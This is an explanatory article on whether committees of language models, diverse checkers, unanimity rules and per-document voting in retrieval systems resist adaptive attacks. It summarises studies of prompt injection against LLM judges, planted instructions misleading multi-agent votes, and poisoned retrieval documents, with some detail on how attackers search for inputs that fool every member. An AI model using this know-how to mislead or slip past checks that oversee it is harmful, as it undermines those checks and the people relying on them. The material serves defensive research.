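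Measured success rates also depend heavily on who is attacking. When OpenAI tested the same automated attacker in a replica of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the tested scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in only a small share.

The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), a second-hand account on a technology site, gives more recent rates for a Gray Swan benchmark. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 5.9% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. With a tenfold gap between models, a committee of the strongest model and two weaker ones could again be easier to attack than the strongest model alone. But these rates are for individual models and do not show which attacks work on several of them. Gray Swan relaunched its competition in October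 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). If the organisers again run the winning attacks against every model, the results would show whether the overlap between models has shrunk along with their failure rates.

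## How do committees of models fare when they are attacked?

The transfer tests used attacks made for one model against other models. An attacker who knows that a system uses several models can instead search for one input that defeats the whole system. Researchers call someone who does this an adaptive attacker. Tests that leave out this attacker can make a committee look much safer than it is.

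### Combined defences for image classifiers

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues asked whether combining several weak defences can produce a strong one. They studied three combinations for image classifiers and designed an attack for each.

Feature squeezing runs one classifier on three versions of a picture: the original, one with fewer shades and one that has been smoothed. Reducing the shades or smoothing the picture tends to remove an attacker's small changes, so the three results differ and the system rejects the picture. A second defence uses 21 classifiers, made up of one generalist trained on all ten digits and twenty specialists each trained on some of them. Ten specialists cover each digit, and the system gives a confident answer only if the generalist and all ten specialists for a digit agree on it. The third defence, which He and colleagues assembled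 themselves from three published detectors, rejects a picture if any detector flags it.

Feature squeezing had distinguished attacks from genuine pictures with 99.74% accuracy when the attackers did not know about it. Warren He and colleagues defeated all three combinations. Against feature squeezing and the specialists, they succeeded on every picture they tried. The table gives the average size of the changes they needed. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

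| Combined defence | Pictures | Change needed without it | Change needed against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Small colour photographs | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | Handwritten digits | 3.65 | 3.87 |
| Three detectors | Small colour photographs | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Feature squeezing made the digits harder to attack. A change of 4.76 is equivalent to altering every pixel by about 17% of its range. But reducing the shades, the stronger part of the defense, already forced a change of 3.86 on its own, so adding the smoothing helped little. On the photographs, a change of 0.60 is equivalent to altering every pixel value by about 1%. On average, the three versions of an attacked photograph also agreed more closely than the three versions of a genuine one.

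The group of specialist classifiers most resembles a committee. To make eleven classifiers agree on a wrong digit chosen in advance, an attacker had to change the image only 6% more than to fool one classifier.

### Why a committee must be tested as one target

To attack the specialists, He and colleagues searched for a picture that made the following total as small as possible:

(size of the change)² + c × (sum of the penalties from all the relevant classifiers).

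A classifier's penalty is high until it gives the attacker's chosen answer, and c sets how much the penalties count relative to the size of the change. Because the sum includes every classifier, the search moves toward pictures that mislead them all, so the attack doesn't depend on a picture that misleads one classifier also misleading the rest.

A search against all three detectors at once found pictures that evaded every one, with changes too small to see. Testing the combination only with pictures made to evade the weakest detector would have made it seem fairly strong, because those pictures evaded the other two only 21% and 18% of the time.

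A majority vote can also do well in a test and still fail against an adaptive attacker. Suppose a developer collects a thousand attacks on each of three models and finds that none of the 3,000 misleads more than one model, so a majority check would block them all. Each attack came from a search that stopped once it had misled one model, so the collection is little evidence about whether some other input misleads two. An adaptive attacker needs only one such input. Tramèr and colleagues found that two classifiers can share a large region of misleading changes.

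Defences for language models have failed in the same way. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of stacked jailbreak detectors, cites repeated cases in which a defence withstood a fixed set of attacks but failed when an attacker optimised against the system in use. Its own experiments therefore use attackers who know which defence they face, with one stated exception. Several of the detectors were originally tested only against a search that could produce any string of characters. The new tests use fluent text optimised against the quantity each detector computes.

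### Committees of judges

In a doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) reports attacks on models that act as judges. The attacker puts an instruction to the judge in a text submitted for grading. An attack succeeds if it shifts the score by at least two points or reverses a comparison between two answers. A program writes the attacks, starting with 50 versions. It keeps those that work best on a target model, recombines and rewords them, and repeats this for 20 rounds, using 1,000 queries in all.

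| Judge | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 42.9% |
| Committee of three varied models | 39.4% |
| Committee of five varied models | 26.8% |
| Committee of seven varied models | 19.3% |

Maloyan puts the gain from a committee of five to seven models at 47 to 55 percentage points, using Gemma-3-4B, the weakest of the five judges, as the baseline. Compared with Claude 3 Opus, the most robust judge, a committee of three gains 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error of about 7 points. A committee of seven gains about 24 points, which is still considerable.

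However, the attacks were probably not aimed at the committees. The thesis describes the program as a search against a single target model, and Maloyan suggests the committees did well because an attack tailored to one model only partly carries over to others.

The numbers point the same way. Suppose the five judges in the table had formed a committee, and each had failed independently at its own rate. At least three of the five would then have failed together on 66% of the attacks. If their failures had been fully nested, the figure would have been 58%. Both are more than twice the reported 26.8%. The attacks must therefore have been much weaker against most members of the committee than attacks made for those members, unless the committee contained more robust models than the ones in the table. (The committee of seven must have included at least two others.)

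The 19.3% is thus best read as the success rate of an attack made for one model and then used on seven. An attacker who could submit texts to the committee and see its verdicts could run the same search against the committee itself. The 1,000 queries would require 7,000 model calls, but the committee's operator would make them. The results of He and colleagues suggest that this search would succeed more often than the transferred attack.

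The voting rule may also account for part of the gain. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, reported the same success rates against single judges and described a committee that needs at least 60% agreement to reach a decision. A bare majority meets this threshold in a committee of three or five, but four out of seven is only 57%, so an attacker has to mislead five of the seven models. Misleading only four leaves the committee undecided. If undecided cases counted as failed attacks, some of the improvement from five models to seven came from the stricter rule.

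Such a rule also gives the attacker the option of making the judges disagree. Maloyan and Namiot analysed a public contest in which participants wrote essays to do this, and the winners scored highly with texts that would have been useless as essays. Someone who only wants to block a decision could use the same approach.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports that 10% to 19% of attacks succeeded against committees of seven models, and describes mixed committees as the strongest defence in that work. Another defence, three filters used together, let 42.1% of the attacks through. But this ranking is based on attacks made for one model, and may not hold against an attacker who adapts to each defence.

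Maloyan also remarks that committees drawn from one model family gained much less, because their members made the same errors. The evidence for this is thin, since the remark is based on preliminary experiments, and the thesis gives no figures and leaves measurement of the effect to a separate study. But a committee of identical copies of one of the open models would have failed exactly as often as a single copy, because those models ran without random sampling in these tests. Models from one family presumably fall between identical copies and a mixed committee.

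### When most members follow the same bad instruction

The judges voted without seeing one another's answers. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Adelaide University, compared this kind of vote with two methods that let the members communicate. Each committee had five agents running the same model. Some of the agents received a private note that confidently recommended one particular wrong answer, and the others received only the question. The study tested five models on six sets of mathematics, logic and object-tracking problems.

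The table shows published accuracy averaged over all 30 combinations of model and problem set. The last column shows the researchers' own method, in which the agents take turns writing.

| Agents with the bad note | Accuracy of a majority vote | Accuracy with turn-taking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 86.1% | 86.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 46.2% | 74.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 35.2% | 57.4% |

Voting worked well until the note reached a third agent. The average then fell by 40 points, although models differed in how readily they followed the note. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 88% to 15%, while Qwen3-30B fell only from 89% to 80%.

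Counting the answers differently would not solve this. Suppose three agents answer X and two answer Y. X is correct if the two are misled, and Y is correct if the three are misled. A rule that uses only the answers has the same five answers to work with in both cases, so it must get one of them wrong. The researchers prove a general version of this for any rule that treats all agents and all answers alike. To do better, a system needs information about which agents to trust, or it has to consider their reasons.

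With turn-taking, the agents write one answer together in a fixed order, each adding up to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per turn until the answer is complete. Suppose three agents are instructed to recommend a sponsored hotel. An agent without that instruction can write, partway through, that the hotel has too few rooms for the group, and the others must continue from that sentence. The committee produces five answers this way and then votes on them.

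When most of the agents had the bad note, turn-taking was on average 25.1 points more accurate than an ordinary vote. The largest gain was on an object-tracking task with three of five Llama-3.3-70B agents misled, where the vote was 0.8% accurate and turn-taking was 89.1% accurate. Gains were much smaller for some models, and in a few combinations turn-taking did slightly worse than the vote.

To find out why it worked, the researchers examined the unfinished text after each turn on 32 questions. They measured how strongly Llama-3.3-70B, without the bad note, favoured the correct answer over the planted one. They expressed this in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. In complete rounds, a sound agent's turn raised the figure by 0.352 on average, and a misled agent's turn lowered it by 0.047. With two sound agents and three misled ones, a full round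 therefore changes it by

2 × 0.352 − 3 × 0.047 = 0.563,

which multiplies the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 1.8. Three misled agents could not undo the work of two sound ones, perhaps because they had to continue from reasoning that was already partly correct.

Adding jointly written answers did not always help. In a separate test, the researchers gave Llama 4 Scout agents a more forceful note and increased the number of joint answers from 1 to 40. Accuracy rose when three of the five agents were misled but fell when four were. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which adding votes makes the most likely answer more likely to win.

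Turn-taking needs at least one agent that can supply the correct reasoning. These experiments always had one, because the bad instruction was only in some agents' private notes. If it had been in the question, every agent would have read it. The problems also had answers that the agents could check, and the notes never changed. An adaptive attacker might tell the misled agents to write false corrections, which the researchers leave to future work.

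### One agent deciding among misleading peers

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied a committee in which one agent reads five peers' answers, each with a one-sentence reason, and then decides alone. They varied how many peers they told to argue for the same wrong answer, from none to all five.

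The table shows how often the deciding agent was right on two kinds of question. Some are exam questions on science, mathematics and engineering. The others describe people of different races or ethnicities and ask for information the text does not give, so the correct answer is that it cannot be determined.

| Misleading peers | GPT-4o, exam questions | GPT-4o, unanswerable questions | o4-mini, unanswerable questions |
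|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 88.2% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 23.7% | 27.8% |

On the unanswerable questions, one or two misleading peers had almost no effect, but accuracy dropped once they were a majority. The o4-mini model, which works through a problem at length before answering, was no safer. Without peers, GPT-4o scored 46.8% on the exam questions. Five sound peers raised this by 7 points, and five misleading ones lowered it by 27.

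The deciding agent's instructions may have made it too compliant. The agent was told to combine its peers' views into one conclusion and choose an answer based on their responses, rather than to solve the problem itself first. An agent told to check each argument might have resisted better.

Even so, the deciding agent sometimes did much better than a vote among its peers would have. When three of the five peers were misleading, a vote would nearly always have chosen the wrong answer, but GPT-4o was still right on 88.2% of the unanswerable questions because reading the peers' reasons helped it side with the minority.

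A longer argument could also lead an agent to side with a single misleading peer that would lose a vote by four to one. When that peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, the accuracy of a deciding agent running Qwen2.5 14B fell by about 10 points on questions that the text did answer. In several tests, Qwen peers also misled a Qwen agent more than GPT-4o peers did, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. Agents on a committee that all run the same model may therefore be especially susceptible to one another's bad arguments.

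### What discussion adds and what it spreads

Discussion can let a correct minority persuade the others, but it also exposes sound agents to a bad argument they had not seen. *The Consensus Trap* reports evidence of both effects from an ordinary debate, in which all five agents write complete answers, read one another's, revise their own and then vote. Compared with voting without discussion, debate raised accuracy by 4.0 points when most agents had the bad note and lowered it by 5.2 points when most were sound.

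Which effect is larger depends on how often agents accept each kind of argument. Suppose five agents discuss a question, and then each decides independently whether to switch sides. In one case, a misled agent accepts the correction 50% of the time, and a sound agent accepts the bad argument 10% of the time. In the other, the figures are reversed.

| Misled before the discussion | Vote wrong without discussion | Vote wrong if the correction persuades more | Vote wrong if the bad argument persuades more |
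|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0% | 8% | 80% |
| 3 of 5 | 100% | 20% | 92% |

When the correction is more persuasive, discussion lowers the chance of a correct vote by 8 points if two agents start out misled and raises it by 80 points if three do. Discussion would then be worthwhile unless misled minorities were about ten times as common as misled majorities. When the bad argument is more persuasive, discussion turns a vote that was certain to be right into one that is usually wrong.

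An attacker can influence both figures by choosing a question where the correction is hard to explain and by wording the false claim persuasively. If the claim is in a document that all five agents read, it may mislead them all before the discussion starts, leaving no agent to offer the correction.

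## Which differences between copies help?

Copies that read the same document may still respond to it differently. A difference between two copies protects against an attacker if it makes an input that misleads one copy less likely to mislead the other.

Average accuracy does not measure how often a checker fails on the same inputs as the model. Suppose an attacker has found inputs that mislead a model 90% of the time, and a developer has to choose a checker to add. Checker B errs on only 5% of ordinary inputs, but it resembles the model and errs on 80% of the attacker's inputs. Checker C errs on 15% of both kinds of input. B does better in ordinary tests, but the attack fools both the model and B 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8), compared with 13.5% for the model and C.

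| Difference | What it separates | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples | random draws | the model and the whole input |
| Prompts or roles | instructions and emphasis | the model's knowledge and habits, the documents |
| Models from different companies | training methods and some training data | much public text, the question, the documents |
| A program or proof checker | fixed rules instead of learned judgement | the statement it has to check |
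| A person | experience and ways of reading | the documents and common misconceptions |
| Information the attacker cannot change | the evidence behind the answer | any question or proposed answer that the attacker has influenced |

### Samples, prompts and models

Repeated samples fail the test. The draws are independent, but an input with p(x) above one half misleads most of them.

Giving the copies different prompts could help more, since a copy instructed to look for unsupported claims might flag a passage that another copy accepts. But an attacker who knows the prompts can add apparent support for the claims. In the programming tests by Nogueira and colleagues, varying the prompt style hardly improved the vote's reliability, although those prompts were not meant to resist attacks.

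Models from different companies differ more than copies of one model do, and some attacks work on only one of them. But they also share many mistakes on ordinary questions, and they all receive the same question and documents.

Experiments with N-version programming show how much a shared specification can matter. Bishop describes one in which three versions of a reactor-shutdown program, written in three languages, followed a single specification. Of the 104 faults in the programs, 12 came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the other 92 faults but only 2 of those 12. In ten cases, two of the three versions had the same fault, which is enough to win a vote.

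Flaws in a shared specification do not always cause the same fault in every version, though. In another reactor project, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote one version. Testing found seven faults, all caused by gaps or ambiguities in the requirements. Five of these appeared in only one version each, because the programmers had interpreted the text differently.

### A correct minority among models from three companies

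In *Minority Sentinel*, Chuan He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a vote among models from different companies rejects a correct answer. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six public tests of science, mathematics, common sense and factual knowledge. Each model had a different role, such as strict auditor or challenger. They first answered alone, then read one another's answers over two rounds of debate, then voted.

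On 686 questions (39%), the final vote was two against one. The outvoted model was right on 175 of these, or about a quarter. The majority was right on 74.3% of all questions. A perfect rule for choosing among the three answers would have been right on 84.3%, because no model was right on the other 15.7%. So even with three companies and three roles, no rule that picks one of the models' answers could have fixed about 60% of the vote's failures.

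These figures may exaggerate the problem. The majority was right on only 70.8% of the questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but models like these usually solve well over 90% of them. The sample may have contained unusually hard questions, or the grading may have rejected some correct answers, as it did in Chen's first results.

Always siding with the minority would have corrected 175 votes but turned 511 correct ones wrong. Chuan He and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier, which combines many small decision trees, to predict whether the minority was right from the record of the debate. It uses 22 features, such as how often the models endorsed each side's reasoning, how many changed their answer and whether the outvoted model kept its position throughout. Eight are GPT-4o's assessments of the reasoning.

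The classifier reversed 48 votes, 39 of them correctly, which raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. When GPT-4o read the debates and decided which votes to reverse, it made 70 correct reversals and 94 wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Chuan He and colleagues attribute the drop to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. That is plausible, and the classifier still gained 1.4 points without GPT-4o's assessments, so most of its information came from how the models behaved. But the classifier also had two advantages unrelated to blind spots: it was trained on debates with known answers, and it reversed a vote only when its confidence passed a threshold tuned to each test. With the best single threshold for all six tests, the gain was 1.1 points.

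Nobody was trying to mislead the models in these tests. A planted document could give two models what look like separate reasons for the same false claim, and the classifier tends to trust a majority with its own arguments.

### Programs, proof checkers and people

Persuasive wording cannot directly influence a program that runs proposed code against a set of tests, because the program does not process the argument for the code. It also cannot influence a proof checker, which accepts a formal proof only if each step follows from fixed rules. For attacks that work through language, these checkers differ from a model far more than a second model does.

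A proof checker's usefulness depends on the statement it checks. Suppose an attacker's document causes a model to count a customer's discount twice. If the model then writes a formal statement of the price with both discounts, a proof checker can confirm that the arithmetic is correct, but the price is still wrong. Tests written by a model that has been misled by the document have the same weakness. The statement or the tests need to come from someone who has not relied on the attacker's text.

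A person would probably ignore a string of odd characters that misleads a model. A false appeal to authority is more likely to mislead both, particularly if the person has little time or reads only the model's summary.

Nuclear engineers apply the same idea to whole systems. Canada's CANDU reactors have two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so either can stop the reactor without a vote. Bishop argues that this kind of diversity may be more useful than several programs written to one specification, because those programs can all correctly implement the same wrong requirement.

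### Information the attacker cannot change

Suppose an email says that a supplier has a new bank account, and three models read it before approving a payment. A convincing email may mislead all three. A program that compares the account number with the one in the signed contract will reject the payment however well the email is written. The protection comes from the contract, so it lasts only as long as the attacker cannot alter the contract. The program will also reject the payment when a supplier really has changed banks.

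Watts and Sokol's algebra experiment gives some evidence for this approach, because the checkers did not see the pushback that misled the generator. But they read the proposed answer, which the pushback had influenced, and that may be why they still approved some bad answers.

### N-variant systems

Engineers can sometimes build copies so that no attack of a certain kind can succeed on all of them. In *N-Variant Systems* (2006), Cox, Evans and colleagues did this for attacks on a program's memory. John Knight, a member of the team, had shown in an earlier experiment that separately written programs often fail together.

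A program keeps its data and instructions at numbered locations called addresses. Some attacks use a bug to make the program write to an address the attacker chooses, which can give the attacker control of the program. Cox and colleagues automatically produced two variants of a program that behave identically on normal requests. One uses only addresses that begin with the binary digit 0, and the other uses only addresses that begin with 1.

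Suppose that addresses have four digits, and that the attacker wants to change a value stored at 0101 in the first variant and 1101 in the second. The defence works as follows:

1. The system sends every input to both variants.
2. A normal request contains no addresses. Each variant looks up the value at its own address, and both produce the same result.
3. An attack of this kind must contain an address. If it contains 0101, it may take over the first variant, but that address does not exist in the second, which crashes. If it contains 1101, the second variant may be taken over and the first crashes.
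4. A monitor delays any action that affects the outside world until both variants request the same one. If either variant crashes, the monitor blocks the other's action and can restart both from a clean state.

No address begins with both 0 and 1, so the attack cannot succeed on both variants. The defence does not rely on a secret, so an attacker gains no advantage from knowing exactly how it works.

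The guarantee depends on two properties. Normal equivalence means that the variants remain in matching states while they process normal inputs. Detection means that any attack in the chosen class that compromises one variant causes a visible error in another. If A₀ and A₁ are the sets of attacks in the class that compromise the first and second variants, detection implies that

A₀ ∩ A₁ = ∅,

which means that the two sets have no attack in common. Teams who write programs separately can only hope that the overlap is small. Cox and colleagues designed the variants so that there is none, and an attacker therefore has nothing to find by searching.

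Attacks outside the class can still succeed. Some memory attacks overwrite whatever lies a certain distance from a known position. They don't need a full address, so they can work on both variants. An attack that changes only the later digits of an existing address can also work on both. If the original program shows one customer's records to another, both variants will do the same.

Each further class of attack needs its own defence. Cox and colleagues defended against attacks that insert new instructions by putting a tag in front of every genuine instruction, with a different tag for each variant. An inserted instruction cannot carry both tags, so at least one variant will not run it. Their method takes n + 1 variants to protect against n classes, because each class needs a pair that differs only in the relevant way. *Security through Redundant Data Diversity* (2008), by Nguyen-Tuong, Evans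 and colleagues, extended the approach to a class of attacks that corrupt data.

The main drawback is doing the computation twice. With the split addresses, a lightly loaded web server took about 18% longer to respond, and a fully loaded one handled 48% less traffic. It is also hard to keep the variants behaving the same way on normal inputs. In an early version, the variants ran on separate machines, and a harmless difference such as a time stamp could look like an attack.

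### Why persuasive text is different

No equivalent guarantee is known for persuasive text. The memory defence works because every attack in the class must contain an address, and a developer can change which addresses are valid without changing what the program does. A persuasive false claim doesn't have to contain anything comparable. It works through its meaning, which the copies have to understand to do their job. Having one copy read the document in French translation might disrupt a string of characters optimised to mislead a model, but a false claim would survive a good translation.

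Detection would also fail. A program crashes when it uses an invalid address, but a misled model returns a plausible answer, so the monitor detects nothing unusual if all the copies accept the claim.

Tags do not solve the problem for language models either. In an N-variant system, separate software checks the tags and refuses to run any instruction without the right one. A developer can also tag the user's instructions to distinguish them from those in a document, but a language model reads tagged and untagged text together, and nothing forces it to ignore the untagged part.

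### Image classifiers trained to have different weaknesses

Even without a guarantee, developers can try to reduce the overlap between their models' weaknesses. In *DVERGE*, Huanrui Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained committees of image classifiers with this aim.

One training method starts with two photographs, such as a cat and a ship. A program makes small changes to the picture of the cat until one classifier's internal numbers closely match those it computes for the ship. The picture still looks like a cat, but that classifier will tend to call it a ship. The program then trains the other classifiers to label the same picture as a cat. It repeats this with each classifier as the source of misleading pictures, so that the classifiers learn to rely on different details.

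With the new method, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that defeated one classifier in a committee of three also misled another, compared with 60% to 70% with one earlier method. But in one committee of five that used the new method, 79% of the attacks on one member also worked on another.

The table shows the accuracy of committees of eight classifiers on small colour photographs. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 3% of its range. Adversarial training, the usual alternative, trains the classifiers on attacks designed to fool them.

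| Training | No attack | Attacks made for ordinary committees | Attacks made for another committee trained the same way | Attacks made for the committee itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | not tested | 48.9% |
| Both methods | 85.0% | 76.8% | not tested | 40.8% |

DVERGE added a lot of protection against attackers who knew nothing about it, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs only slightly. Half of that protection disappeared when the attacker trained a similar committee to practise attacks on, and most of it disappeared when the attacker had full access.

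The committee of three shows most clearly why low transfer is not enough. Attacks on one member misled another at most 6% of the time, but attacks on the whole committee reduced its accuracy to 2.2%. Many pictures could mislead the committee, but the transfer test only used pictures designed to mislead a single member. A majority vote might have done somewhat better, because these committees average their members' probabilities, which allows one very confident member to outweigh two hesitant ones.

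*TRS*, a 2021 paper on a competing method, tested DVERGE independently and found that it was 37.1% accurate on photographs when an attacker with full access could change each pixel value by up to 1%. This is close to the 37.4% that Yang and colleagues had reported for three classifiers. *TRS* also found that DVERGE's accuracy on handwritten digits fell to zero under an attack that limited the total change to a picture instead of the change to each pixel. The competing method was 23.3% accurate in that test but only 1.4% accurate when the attack was stronger.

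*TRS* also explains why it is not enough to train two classifiers to be sensitive to different changes. For any picture, some direction of change increases a classifier's error fastest. Two classifiers can be trained so that these directions are at right angles, in the hope that a step that hurts one will barely affect the other. But if the directions shift sharply from one point to the next, the classifiers' boundaries can still be close together, and a slightly larger step crosses both. The classifiers also need to be smooth, meaning that these directions change only gradually. In the 1% test on photographs, committees trained only for right angles scored 0%, while those trained for smoothness as well scored 50.5%. The mathematical limit on transfer that *TRS* derives applies only to small changes, which have no obvious counterpart when an attacker can write a document from scratch.

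Published results for such committees may also be too favourable. Yu, Gao and Xu, in *MORA* (2022), found that tests using the best attacks of the time considerably overestimated the committees' robustness. *CARE* (2024), a study of security applications, found that an adaptive attack easily defeats a simple committee. It reports better results for its own method, which combines training on attacks with a search for the most robust weighting of the members.

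### Majority or unanimity

Under a unanimity rule, a system acts only if all copies agree, and otherwise stops or asks for help. An N-variant system, for example, stops when its variants disagree. One copy that resists an attack is therefore enough to block it. Under a majority rule, two of three must resist, so two similar models can outvote an added proof checker or person that detects the problem.

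If each of three copies fails on input x with probability p(x), and their random draws are independent, all three fail with probability p(x)³.

| p(x), one copy | Attack succeeds under majority | Attack succeeds under unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 72.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under unanimity, adding copies never makes an attack more likely to succeed, even when p(x) is above one half. But each added copy helps little when p(x) is high. When p(x) is 90%, eleven copies all fail together 31% of the time, so an attacker who can keep trying would need about three attempts on average.

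The price is more false alarms. Suppose each of three copies objects to 2% of harmless inputs. If the objections are independent, the system stops on

1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

of harmless inputs. With seven copies, it would stop on 13.2%. A majority of three would object to only 0.12%. Out of 10,000 harmless inputs, the three copies would stop 588 under unanimity and 12 under majority. If all three always objected to the same inputs, unanimity would stop only 2%, so the variety that helps against attacks can also add false alarms. An attacker who only wants to halt the system has an easier task too, since provoking one copy is enough.

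If stopping is safe, two copies can be better than three. Bishop compares a pair of versions that stops when they disagree with a set of three that follows the majority, on the pessimistic assumption that all faulty versions fail in the same way. If each version has a 10% chance of containing a fault, the pair has a 1% chance (0.1²) of being unsafe and the set of three has a 2.8% chance. As faults become rarer, the risk with three versions approaches three times the risk with two.

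An aircraft's controls must keep working, so Airbus uses several pairs of computers with different software. If the two computers in a pair disagree by more than a set margin, that pair shuts down and another takes over.

Neither a majority vote nor a unanimity rule helps when an input misleads every copy. In the TRAP committee of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, 10.0% to 11.3% of injections misled all three models, so a unanimity rule would have let them through. A majority vote would have let through more, and so would GPT-5 alone. But if the attacker had first kept only the injections that worked on GPT-5, 79% to 89% of those would also have defeated the unanimity rule.

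### The cost of adding a weaker model

A developer who wants a different model may have to accept a weaker one. Suppose a strong model fails 1% of the time and joins two weaker models that each fail at rate w. If their failures are independent, a majority vote fails with probability

w² + 2 × 0.01 × w − 2 × 0.01 × w².

If a strong model fails on 1% of inputs and two weaker models each fail on about 9%, a majority vote among the three also fails on about 1%, provided their failures are independent. With weaker models that fail less often than that, the vote would be more reliable than the strong model alone. But if the two weaker models fail on the same 9% of inputs, the vote fails on all of them, nine times as often as the strong model alone. Whether adding a weaker model helps therefore depends mostly on how much its failures overlap with the others'.

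Under unanimity, a weaker model cannot make an attack easier, but it can prevent useful work. The TRAP committee would complete at most 67% of its ordinary tasks if all three members had to succeed, because that is DeepSeek-R1's own rate. It would complete about 49% if the members' failures were independent. With Llama 4 Maverick in place of DeepSeek-R1, the limit would be 22%. A developer can reduce this loss by requiring unanimity only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, and letting the strongest model handle the rest alone.

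## Can the input be divided so that no part of it reaches every copy?

Suppose a program uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), answering questions by searching the web and giving a language model the ten best documents it finds. One document, written by an attacker, contains a false claim that misleads any copy of the model that reads it. The claim misleads all ten copies if each reads all ten documents. Giving each copy a different document limits the claim to one copy, which the other nine can outvote. This works even if the copies are identical, because they receive different inputs.

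Giving each copy different documents does not protect against an attacker who can influence the wording of the question, because every copy still receives the question. This method also requires several documents that each contain the answer. If the only evidence about a supplier's bank account is one email, a copy that reads a different document has no information about the account.

### How large a lead the vote needs

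Let W be the number of good documents that lead a copy to the most popular answer, and R the number that lead to the runner-up. An attacker who adds b bad documents does the most damage by making them all support the runner-up, which then has R + b votes. The most popular answer still wins if

W − R > b.

Suppose four of the good documents support the right answer, one supports a wrong answer and the rest don't address the question. The right answer leads by three votes, so it still wins if the attacker adds two bad documents, but a third would produce a tie. New documents push others out of the top ten, so W and R count only the good documents that remain. If the attacker can alter existing documents, each alteration may move a vote from the leader to the runner-up, so the leader must start more than 2b votes ahead to withstand b alterations.

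Each copy can also read several documents, which lets it combine information but leaves fewer votes. The table shows the best case, in which every copy that reads only good documents gives the right answer.

| Documents per copy | Votes from ten documents | Bad documents the vote can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

### RobustRAG

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence called RobustRAG, which uses this principle under the name isolate-then-aggregate. For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG counts votes. Written answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version therefore extracts keywords from each copy's answer, discards the rare ones and prompts the model to answer the question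 from the remaining keywords alone. Another writes a single answer one word at a time, adding up the probabilities that the copies give to each possible next word. Since no probability can exceed 1, one bad document can change each total by at most 1.

Xiang and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test questions guaranteed a correct answer whatever the bad documents contain, even if the attacker knows the whole system. With one bad document in ten, it was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% on questions with short written answers. It fell to zero when half the documents were bad. These are worst-case figures. Under two actual attacks, the system answered 51% to 72% of the short-answer questions correctly. The attacker's answer appeared at most 15% of the time, compared with 37% to 97% without the defence.

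The calculation requires the good documents and the right answer, so it can only measure performance on a test set. A user can't use it to check whether a particular answer is safe.

RobustRAG's effect on accuracy without an attack depended on the version. On one set of recent news questions, a model that read all ten documents together was right 69% of the time, compared with 71% for the keyword version and 62% for the step-by-step version. Giving each copy three documents removed the loss but lowered certified accuracy. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

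The keyword version is also vulnerable when it combines the answers. For short answers, it keeps a keyword that appears in three of the answers or in 20% of them, whichever is fewer. If all ten copies find an answer, a keyword must appear in two, but if only five do, one is enough, so keywords from a single bad document can reach the model that writes the final answer.

### Answers that need several documents

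*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested RobustRAG on three sets of 100 questions, with ten documents per question. In the attack, one of the ten documents argued for a particular wrong answer. The table averages the results for three small models.

| Questions | Accuracy without attack, documents read together | Accuracy without attack, RobustRAG | Attack success, documents read together | Attack success, RobustRAG |
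|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-MARCO | 82% | 81% | 33% | 7% |
| Natural Questions | 73% | 65% | 39% | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 73% | 56% | 57% | 29% |

HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one document. For example, one document may name a film's director and another may give the director's birthplace, so a copy given only one of them lacks the information to answer where the film's director was born. Dividing the documents lowered accuracy on these questions by about 18 percentage points. The attack also succeeded more often than on the other two sets, probably because fewer copies produced a correct answer to counter the false one.

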